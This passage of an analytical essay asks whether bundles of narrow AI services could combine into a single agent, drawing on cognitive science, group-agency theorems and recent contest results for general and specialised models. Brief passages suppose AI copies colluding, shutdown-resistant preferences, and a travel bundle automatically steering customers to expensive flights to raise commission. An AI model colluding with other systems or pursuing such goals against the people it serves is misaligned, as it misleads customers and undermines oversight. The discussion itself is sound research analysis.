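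They then gave 16 students a spatial task instead. The students had to picture a block letter, move around its corners in their minds, and say "yes" or "no" to whether each corner was, for example, at the top or bottom. This reduced their success from 89% to 52%, which suggests that the combining depends on spatial thinking at least as much as on language. The evidence that the spatial task was more disruptive than shadowing is weaker, because the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. The task also involved language, because the students had to understand a spatial phrase and answer aloud.

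If grammar does the combining, repeating meaningful prose should interfere with reorientation more than repeating nonsense does. *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation* (Bek, Blades and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 24 adults, who reoriented well above chance in both conditions and, if anything, slightly worse with nonsense syllables. A later study, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, found that repeating prose interfered only when there were both unclear instructions and distracting visual information.

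The evidence from people with little language is mixed. Adults with global aphasia, which severely damages both speech and understanding, did as well as other adults at reorienting, though they had spoken for years before losing the ability. In Nicaragua, deaf people who grew up before a full sign language had developed there did worse than a later group who learned it. They still found the correct corner 67.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. They also did worse on a spatial task that didn't involve reorienting. Hyde (2010) describes a deaf teenager with a poor spatial vocabulary who could use room shape and landmarks separately but had trouble combining them. This fits the language hypothesis well, but it is only one case.

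Language therefore isn't necessary for combining shape and colour, though it can help. Twyman and colleagues report that children who couldn't yet do the task often succeeded after an adult told them that the red wall could help. The hint doesn't mention left or right, so it probably worked by drawing their attention to the wall. Twyman and colleagues favour a theory in which the mind weights each cue by how noticeable it is, how reliable it seems and how useful it has been before. They admit that the theory is still too general to make precise predictions.

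Toddlers can have two useful pieces of information and fail to use them together. In a small unfamiliar room they ignored the blue wall, but in a larger room they used it. Four- and five-year-olds used it even in a small room after a few practice trials. So one failure in a test doesn't show that the services in a bundle can't combine their information.

### The global workspace

Another candidate for what joins the parts of the mind is a global workspace, which doesn't depend on language. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, taking the idea partly from AI programs in which specialised parts shared a "blackboard". In his theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and they compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once. The brain then broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes. According to Baars,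 the contents of the workspace are what a person is conscious of at that moment.

Barrett's pool holds many items at once, and each module picks out those that fit it. A global workspace instead sends one item to every specialist at the same time. Competition over which item is broadcast settles conflicts between specialists, and because all of them receive it, the system doesn't need to work out which specialist should get it.

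The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed the idea into a theory of the brain. They proposed that neurons with long connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, link distant areas. When something reaches consciousness, activity in this network should rise suddenly and sustain itself, which they call ignition. In one of their experiments, words hidden from awareness by other images mainly activated visual areas, while visible words also activated parietal and prefrontal areas.

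In 2005 Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and Baars argued that this design eases the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything. They thought Fodor had pictured one central process searching all of a person's beliefs. In a workspace, each specialist checks only whether it has something to add to the current broadcast, and all of them check at once. If 10,000 specialists each needed a twentieth of a second, checking in turn would take more than eight minutes, but checking in parallel would take a twentieth of a second plus the time for the competition.

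In the travel bundle, the workspace might first broadcast the customer's long flight. An air travel service could respond that passengers sit still for hours. After the workspace broadcast this, a medical service could add that sitting still raises the risk of blood clots, and the records service could then report that the customer had one in April. Nobody would need to connect the records service to the booking service, and no single service would need to contain the information for every step.

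Broadcasting improves on a fixed list of connections, but the chain of messages could fail at any step. The broadcast about the flight might also prompt messages about passports, baggage and wedding presents. If one of these kept winning the competition, the message about the clot would never be broadcast. Checking in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total work, and each specialist still has to recognise when its knowledge bears on an unfamiliar message. Broadcasting also helps more with isotropic reasoning than with Quinean reasoning, because no specialist has access to the whole body of belief.

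### The 2025 test

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, tested Dehaene's version of the theory against a rival, integrated information theory. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its location is mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted, and laboratories that favoured neither collected the data. The consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

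The experimenters showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, as the workspace updated its contents. Finally, it predicted brief synchronised activity between frontal and visual areas.

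Some of these predictions held. The experimenters could tell from frontal activity what category of thing a person was looking at, and they found synchronised activity between frontal and visual areas. But they couldn't tell from prefrontal activity some other things that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned. The predicted burst of activity when the picture disappeared was also mostly missing. This failure is more serious, because the theory's supporters had committed to that prediction in advance. They can reply that people may not have paid attention to a picture vanishing. Integrated information theory did no better, since the sustained synchronised activity it predicted at the back of the brain didn't appear.

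These results are evidence against the simple view that everything a person is conscious of appears in full detail in a prefrontal workspace. They have much less bearing on whether broadcasting can join specialists into a general reasoner, because the participants only looked at pictures and watched for particular ones, and did not need to connect facts from unrelated subjects. An engineer could also build a workspace that worked well even if the human brain had nothing like it.

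A workspace alone wouldn't make a bundle of services an agent. It could broadcast a goal as easily as a fact, but the next broadcast would replace that goal. If the goal were to plan a customer's June wedding, some service would have to store it and keep returning it to the workspace until then.

### Did separate intelligences join in prehistory?

The archaeologist Steven Mithen argued in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996) that the joining of the parts of the human mind left archaeological traces. He thought that earlier humans, including Neanderthals, had separate intelligences for dealing with people, understanding animals and plants, and making tools, like chapels in a cathedral with thick walls between them. In his account, ideas began to move freely among these intelligences between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. He called this cognitive fluidity.

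Mithen's evidence was what people made. Neanderthals were skilled at working stone and must have known a lot about the animals they hunted, yet he saw little sign that they designed different weapons for different prey. Later people did, and they also made art that combined subjects. An ivory figure from a cave in Germany, about 40,000 years old, has a human body and the head of a lion. Its carver had to combine knowledge of ivory, lions and people.

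Mithen thought language caused the change. At first people talked mainly about one another, but as they began to mention tools and animals, conversation carried knowledge between the separate intelligences. As in Carruthers's account, the coordination layer emerged from something that served another purpose. Mithen also gives a date for the change, which archaeologists can check.

Archaeological evidence has weakened the case for this date. In a 2000 review, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that Mithen and others had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for a change in the human mind. In Africa, blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance trade appeared at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved patterns on ochre and made shell beads about 75,000 years ago.

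Older finds also weaken the idea that the intelligences were once largely closed off from each other. Wooden spears found among the bones of butchered horses at Schöningen in Germany are at least 200,000 years old, and their makers had evidently thought about tools and prey together. Neanderthals stuck stone points to handles with tar they made from birch bark. Mithen could accept that the intelligences joined much earlier and more gradually, but then the finds would no longer be evidence of a particular event that joined them.

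Inferring how minds work from what people left behind is also risky. Wood and leather rarely survive, and people may have an ability long before they have a reason to use it. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a computer model to show that larger and better-connected populations could build up and keep complicated skills that small, isolated groups would lose. In their model, people's abilities stay the same and only the number of others they can learn from changes. If this is what happened, at least some of the joining that Mithen attributed to individual minds took place between people.

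## When a group of agents becomes an agent

Groups of people can build up skills that no member could have invented alone. Some groups, such as companies, also seem to have aims, and outsiders explain their behaviour much as they would a person's. If people with limited roles can form a group whose aims differ from their own, perhaps AI services with limited tasks can too.

### Committees, companies and strikes

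*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as anything that represents how things are and what it is aiming for, and acts accordingly. List, a philosopher, thinks that companies, courts and states can qualify. Economists explain a firm's prices by assuming that it maximises profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List argues that if our best theories can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because physicists need it in their explanations.

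Agents can cooperate without becoming a single agent. When workers go on strike or villagers build something for common use, List thinks the only agents involved are the individuals. Conversely, a group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about what it should do. By this standard, three AI services that exchange messages to plan one trip are more like the villagers than like a company.

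A theory can be useful without being accurate, so List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists of. For example, support staff might be able to predict what the travel bundle will do by assuming that it is trying to get the customer to Lisbon. Engineers could then check whether anything in the system stores that goal and acts on it, which is much harder to do with a government.

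### Two premises and a conclusion

An agent's beliefs have to be reasonably consistent, or it will act at cross purposes. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that voting can give a group inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. In their example, which comes from legal scholarship, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

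| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they proved that it affects many procedures besides majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No procedure can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgements, including everything that follows from them, while meeting three conditions:

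1. *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
2. *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which members hold which views.
3. *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on each claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, in the same way for every claim.

The court example shows why. Three claims each have exactly two supporters: that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. A procedure that ignores who voted and treats all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, and rejecting them means holding the defendant liable despite finding no valid contract and no breach.

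Real groups avoid the problem by giving something up. Majority voting works for an odd number of people if their opinions line up along a single scale, such as left to right, but a group can't count on that. A group can let one person decide, which abandons anonymity. It can also require a larger majority, which by List and Pettit's formula must be more than two thirds when there are three questions. In a court of three that means all the judges, so this court would decide nothing. Or the group can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which abandons systematicity. The court would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree.

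A group can even make a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so two out of three accept each premise and nobody supports the sacrifice. If they vote on each premise instead of on the sacrifice itself, the group will give up the pay rise.

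The same difficulty arises over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority of its members may oppose cuts to anything else. The party can stay consistent only if its earlier decisions constrain the new one or if it revises them, so it needs a record of its commitments as well as a way to count votes.

A company might likewise ask three medical models whether the customer's blood clot is still dangerous, whether the flight is long enough to matter, and whether to postpone the trip. Majority voting could produce the court's contradiction, and a rule that deduced the third answer from the first two would remove it. The bundle would then give advice that most of its models had voted against. It wouldn't have a goal, since it could answer the question and stop, as a court does after a case. The theorem also gives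 some reason to doubt that agency would appear by accident, because counting votes is one of the easiest ways to join services and doesn't reliably produce even coherent beliefs. But customers complain about contradictory advice, so engineers would have a commercial reason to add a rule that prevents it.

### Adding up preferences

Agents need coherent preferences too. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the best-known theorem about combining them. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes, and it has three assumptions:

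1. Each member's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so some utility function uᵢ represents them.
2. The group's preferences over the same lotteries also meet those conditions, with a utility function u.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The conclusion, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives it, is that there are fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

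u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The group therefore maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. These three assumptions allow zero or negative weights. If the group must also prefer a lottery whenever at least one member prefers it and none prefers the alternative, all the weights can be positive.

The second assumption already grants the whole coherent preferences, so the theorem doesn't show that rational parts add up to a rational whole, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an imagined AI that serves everyone, states the assumption explicitly in its first axiom, that the AI is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

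A group can easily fail to meet that assumption. Suppose the booking service gives flight A a score of 1 and flight B a score of 0, while a health service gives them 0 and 1. To be fair, the company has the bundle judge each option by the lower of the two services' expected scores. Both flights get 0, so the bundle is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between them has an expected score of 0.5 for each service, so the bundle prefers the toss to either flight. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rule this out, because anyone indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and a toss between them. The company's rule is sensible and never overrides a unanimous preference, but the bundle isn't maximising the expected value of any utility function.

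Drexler is right that a system of rational parts need not maximise anything. But if a company wants its coordinator to choose consistently, and to respect the services' preferences when they all agree, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the coordinator has to maximise a weighted sum of the services' utilities. That sum may still cover only a narrow matter, such as which flight to book.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out that it doesn't extend well to the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which people have their own probabilities. Services trained on different data would often assign different probabilities to an airline cancelling a flight. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to members and groups that can't rank every pair of options.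 Such a group has a set of weightings instead of Harsanyi's single one, and it prefers one option to another only when the first ranks higher under every weighting.

### Parts with vetoes

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thought that such gaps were normal. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that changes nothing unless every member agrees. In the travel bundle, the booking service might veto any change that costs more, and the health service might veto any change that makes the journey longer. Given a cheap flight with a long stopover and an expensive direct one, the customer would then keep whichever the bundle booked first.

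This differs from indifference, because an indifferent customer would switch flights for a one-dollar discount, but the bundle would refuse to switch whichever flight it started with. Nobody could drain its budget through a series of trades that ended where it began, either, because each trade has to satisfy both services.

Wentworth showed that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they don't run in a circle. He applied the idea to markets, which are very hard to exploit but generally have no utility function. If last year's trading enriched farmers and not bakers, the same prices will lead to different purchases this year, and the traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth. He also suspected that human minds work like committees. But since any preferences that meet these conditions can be represented as a committee's,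 being able to represent a system this way doesn't show that there is a committee inside it.

A bundle of vetoes looks attractive for safety because it would often leave things as they were and would never sacrifice one service's concern for another's.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that parts with vetoes do better if they sign a contract that gives the whole complete preferences. Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share. Leaving out sausage, which they both like best, their utilities are:

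| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No utility function can represent the pair's preferences. If the pair's having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Those two would then have equal utility, even though both agents prefer pepperoni.

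Suppose John and David start with cheese and get two offers to swap, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni, so that there are nine equally likely sequences. They accept the first offer whatever it is, since anything beats cheese. After that, the only change they both accept is from mushroom to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, though, they could agree that John will stop vetoing changes from mushroom to anchovy and David will stop vetoing changes from anchovy to pepperoni.

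| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer, so they eat anchovy as often as before. Each one's average utility rises from 19/9 to 20/9. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy, anchovy above mushroom, and mushroom above cheese, so a single utility function describes the pair.

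If half the offers were pepperoni and a quarter each were mushroom and anchovy, the same contract would gain David nothing, because he would lose his anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a coin toss decide at the start whether David gives up his veto. Anchovy then stays at its old frequency, and both parties gain again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them, and that it stops changing only when it has become a utility maximiser.

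They acknowledge several problems. The two people may not find terms that suit them both unless they expect the same offers. It is also odd that the two people in the example think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Bargaining can also fail. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no arrangement can in general ensure that they make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

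The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, that the pair loses out only because each member vetoes any immediate loss. Under his proposed Caprice Rule, a group never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Otherwise, it chooses arbitrarily. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule stops them from keeping the mushroom, because they could end up with pepperoni, which both prefer. They will accept the anchovy, and may then keep it or swap it. Either way, they avoid the loss without deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings.

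Wentworth replied that real systems rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can estimate the chances and compare the resulting gambles, and that if they can't see what they are missing, they have no reason to sign a contract. This seems right about the parts. But a designer or a training process could still detect the loss and fill the gaps, as Thornley accepts. For example, a travel company that reviews thousands of trips would soon notice customers getting bad flights because two services kept blocking each other. It could then replace the vetoes with a rule that each hour saved is worth up to $40. Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps might not object to somebody filling them, which he calls a serious limitation of his proposal.

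The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that vetoes won't last in a commercial bundle, but much less reason to expect that the bundle will become an agent. Even with complete preferences, John and David only accept or refuse whatever pizza comes along, and nothing in the contract would make them go looking for pepperoni.

### Firms and markets

Wentworth and Lorell ask economists why, if markets really lack a single set of preferences, nobody has become rich by arranging the missing contracts. Part of the answer is that contracts cost money. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why companies exist. Anyone who buys in a market has to find out the prices, negotiate each deal and, in a long contract, specify in advance what the other side must do. A firm replaces many of these deals with one, in which an employee agrees to follow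 instructions within certain limits. Coase expected a firm to grow until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as buying the same thing outside.

Firms and markets both coordinate specialists. A loaf of bread may need a farmer, a miller, a baker and a driver, whether they work for one company or sell to one another. But people usually say that a company is trying to do something, and rarely say this of the wheat market. In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that it is a mistake to talk about companies this way. They saw a firm as a meeting point for contracts, with no more motives than a market has.

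Employees and shareholders do pursue their own interests inside a firm, but a firm also has one budget, managers who can move people between tasks, and plans that remain in force when the staff change. A market has none of these. If the miller goes bankrupt, a bread company finds another to keep making bread. A baker in a market may do the same, but the baker is acting for the bakery, and nobody has the job of keeping the whole supply chain going.

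A bundle of AI services would resemble a market if each service charged for its own work, could refuse a job, and had no claim on what the others earned. Jobs could then be allocated by price, with each customer deciding what was worth buying. The bundle would resemble a firm if some component controlled a common budget, could overrule the services, and kept a record of the bundle's overall goal. One way to test this would be to switch off the booking service in May, while customers whose flights had been cancelled still needed to get to Lisbon in June. In a market, those customers would have to find another service themselves, whereas a bundle that worked like a firm would hire or build a replacement, because it would still have the goal of getting them there.

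Ownership doesn't determine whether a group of services acts as one agent. One company could own fifty services and let customers choose among them, as in a market, while fifty separate owners could sign a contract that paid them all only if the customer arrived and gave one service the power to direct the others. Cheap communication doesn't determine it either, because software makes it cheap both to negotiate thousands of small deals, which favours markets, and to supervise thousands of services, which favours firms. Coase noted in 1937 that most inventions affect both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising firms.

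The travel company is also a group agent by List's standard, with staff, a budget and a revenue target. Its managers might adjust the coordinator's weights every quarter to earn more commission. The bundle would then steer customers towards expensive flights, although no service was built to do that and no customer asked for it. As long as the managers adjust the weights themselves, the goal belongs to the company and the people who run it. If they automate the adjustments and set the software to keep increasing commission, the software will have that goal too.

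## How general models displaced separate services

A company building the travel bundle today would probably rent one general model and give it three sets of instructions, rather than train separate models for calendars, flights and medical records. In 2019, Drexler had expected separate systems. The change matters for safety because a model that can only book flights stays narrow for lack of other abilities, while a general model that books flights stays narrow only as long as something else keeps it to that job.

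### What readers expected in 2019

After Drexler's report came out, LessWrong readers tried to list its boldest predictions for the next ten years. Shah pointed out that "general" could mean two things. He read the report as implying poor returns to task-general systems, such as an AI that understands the world broadly but is used only for surgery, and good returns to general building blocks. Google Translate, for example, had switched from programs that drew a grammatical tree of each sentence to neural networks, which also work on many other problems. Shah warned that he and Drexler probably disagreed about how much generality mattered, so this reading may be partly his own.

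The prediction about building blocks has held up well, since nearly all leading systems are neural networks of similar design, but the one about task-general systems has done badly, at least for computer work. In July 2026, Anthropic reported how a single model, Claude Opus 5, did on dozens of unrelated tests. It completed 79.2% of a set of difficult software engineering tasks and 70.6% of a set of tasks operating a desktop computer, and it scored 59.8 on a test of professional health questions. Its closest rivals in the comparison were other general models, and developers have since released stronger general models.

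Other predictions from the discussion are harder to score. One reader guessed that Drexler would put the chance of AI research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade at 15%, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group that thought AI needed new fundamental ideas, would put it at 25%. Research hasn't moved away from them, but both estimates were low, so this barely favours either side.

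Another proposal started from a list of difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor and engineer. A job would count as automatable once a public AI service let a skilled person do it in under a quarter of the usual time, or let an unskilled person do it about as fast as a specialist. The prediction was that over 75% of the jobs would qualify within 75% of the time it took to build a single superhuman AI. Nobody can check this until such a system exists. The test also wouldn't distinguish very well between narrow services and a general agent, because one general model could automate every job on the list.

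### The cost of training once

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had left out an economic point. Suppose automating any one task with a system trained from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a company could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to any task for $1 billion.

| Tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted | General model's cost per task |
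|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $10.99 billion |

For one task it makes no difference which approach the company takes. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost about 91 times as much.

Barnett made up the numbers to illustrate the argument, and the result depends on them. In his example, 99.9% of the cost of automating any task pays for something that every other task also needs. If only half of it did, automating 100 tasks with a general model would cost $50.5 trillion, about half the $100 trillion cost of separate systems, instead of 91 times less. People who build separate systems also share nothing in the example, whereas Drexler's development services could reuse data and methods from one project to the next. Someone must also be willing to spend $999 billion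 on the general model before the first task earns any money.

He also concluded that with separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others over decades, while with a general model they would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. He noted, however, that generality comes in degrees and that each version of GPT had been more general than the last. He expected that only a few companies could afford the best general models, so most AI services would be modified versions of those few models and would inherit their faults.

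The example leaves out the cost of running the models, which Barnett expected would keep some services specialised. A very large general model might be worth its running cost for a chief executive's job, but probably not for translation. Suppose the travel company could spend $200,000 on a small booking model that saved half a cent per request. It would recover the money after 40 million requests, so a specialised model might be worthwhile for flight bookings but not for customs declarations.

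One of Barnett's critics replied that events had moved towards the single unified system Drexler had argued against, because every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, so the copies had little to fight over. Barnett answered that the copies didn't make long-term plans or coordinate with each other, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler described. On Barnett's account, a general model had replaced many separate services without becoming a general agent. The critic's point was partly a different one, about how well the copies would agree if they did act together. It still weakens one of Drexler's protections, because he had hoped that differences between AI systems would make it hard for them to collude.

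### Contest systems and their successors

Barnett's argument is about cost, so a specialised system might still do better work than a general one. Two AI developers have entered both specialised and general systems in the same competitions.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The older system, o1-ioi, was a general reasoning model with extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for the contest. It divided each problem into its scored subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on model-generated test inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier contests, chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit. The system scored 213 points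 out of 600, near the middle of the human contestants. Choosing 50 programs per problem at random would have scored 156 on average.

The later model, o3, scored 395.64 with the same limit on submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. They hadn't given o3 a contest strategy, but it had developed one during training. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' answers.

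The hand-built strategy raised the older system's rating on CodeForces, a contest website that rates programmers, from 1807 to 2214. But o3, the next general model, reached 2724 without the strategy, after much more training.

Google DeepMind had a similar experience at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where six problems are worth 42 points. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialised systems the company used that year. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and their combined score was 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions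 took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's general model Gemini replaced the earlier separate systems. It read the 2025 olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, and scored 35. The developers had given it extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about olympiad questions. OpenAI's model also scored 35, and the company said it had used only general-purpose techniques, according to *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*.

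*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that, two months later, an advanced version of the same Gemini model reached gold-medal level in a university programming contest, which AlphaGeometry 2 couldn't have entered.

By 2026, general models had achieved perfect scores at the IMO. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored the maximum of 42. Claude Opus 5 also scored 42, without tools or any system built around it. It wrote four proofs for each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts gave full marks to the six they graded. The problems change every year, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, but the threshold for gold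 was 29 in both 2024 and 2026.

### Where specialised models still lead

Programming contests also provide the best recent evidence for specialisation. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a hand-built method of grouping and ranking programs to bring a freely available general model up to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at the chip company NVIDIA, describes a system tuned for the contest that worked on the 2026 problems during the competition. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant, and was the first AI system to beat the top contestant.

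In tests on the 2025 problems, the researchers gained much more from the method they built around their large model than from tuning it. The method generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from each other, and uses the scores to write better programs in the next round. The model scored about 273 points on a single attempt before tuning and 304 after it, and five rounds of the method raised the score to 502. The version for the live contest learned from solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model, but still scored lower than GLM-5.2 on a single attempt (59.4% against 66.0%). The live contest compared the system with people, so it doesn't show how a leading general model would have done with the same method and the same 760 processors.

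The case for small specialised models is stronger when running costs matter. Ficek and colleagues also tuned a small model that uses 3 billion of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each token. On single attempts at the 2025 problems it scored 48.5%, compared with 45.5% for their untuned large model, which uses 55 billion, though it was slightly behind on two other programming tests. A company that needed only contest programs could therefore get about the same quality with roughly an eighteenth of the calculation per token. But the small model learned from 1.2 million worked solutions written by a larger general model, so its efficiency depended partly on a general model that had already been built.

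Specialised models also seem to keep their lead where the data isn't mostly text. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins after training on shapes measured in laboratories. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. Text about proteins or storms is a poor substitute for that data, and a forecast has to cover the whole atmosphere at once. A general model is more likely to use such systems than to replace them, although it might also help build the next ones.

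General models already gain a lot from narrow tools. On a test of reading specialist charts, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with an image-cropping tool and a place to run code. The cropping tool is a very narrow service, and it remains in use because the general model can call it when needed, so customers no longer have to decide when to use it.

### Experts inside a model

Many large models contain parts called experts, which sound like services. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, the experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each token uses only part of the model, so developers can make the model much larger without needing much more computation to run it.

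The router multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned numbers, which produces a score for each expert. It turns the scores into weights with the same formula that transformers use to weight earlier tokens. If four experts score 3, 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. If the model uses two experts per token, it runs only the first two, and the layer's output is

y = 0.68 × E₁(x) + 0.25 × E₂(x)

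where x is the token's vector and E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the experts' outputs. Nobody tells the router which expert should handle what. It learns this along with everything else in the model, though developers usually have to add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that a typical expert in the two models it tested handles a mixture of mostly unrelated things, rather than a single subject such as medicine or travel. For each expert, it identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered a single subject, its features should all have fallen into one group. If they had nothing in common, they should have fallen into about 17. The average was 11.3 in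 a model from OpenAI and 10.8 in the other model, so an expert's features have a little more in common than chance would produce.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, unrelated subjects seldom come up together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, the router is penalized for using experts unevenly, so it has to spread medical tokens across many experts when a batch of training text is mostly about medicine.

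Other studies also find that experts don't correspond closely to subjects as people define them, though they don't find the experts interchangeable. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the subject. It also cites earlier work on multilingual models that found some experts were used more for particular languages. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined individual neurons inside experts and found that each expert serves several subjects, but the router tends to use it for those in which it has more than its share of specialised neurons.

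Fodor worried that whatever sorts inputs for specialised parts would itself need to be intelligent. The router in each layer of these models accepts every token and does very little computation. It can be this simple because earlier layers have already encoded much of the token's meaning in context. The intelligence Fodor expected the sorter to need is spread through the rest of the model.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model aren't services in any sense that would help with safety. An expert doesn't produce a result that anyone could check, and it has no separate store of information. Specialisation reduces the computation needed to run the model without limiting what the model as a whole can do.

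### Specialists that exist only during training

Developers also build specialists and then merge them. They train one copy of a model intensively on mathematics, for instance, and another on programming. The specialists then produce many answers, and developers train a single model to imitate those answers, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its V3.2 model in 2025, with specialists in subjects such as mathematics, programming and web search. Ficek and colleagues started their larger contest model from a similar specialist, whose reasoning abilities NVIDIA had already passed on to a general-purpose model.

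One advantage is that each specialist can have its own rewards and training schedule without disturbing the others. The developer still ends up with one product to test, run and sell.

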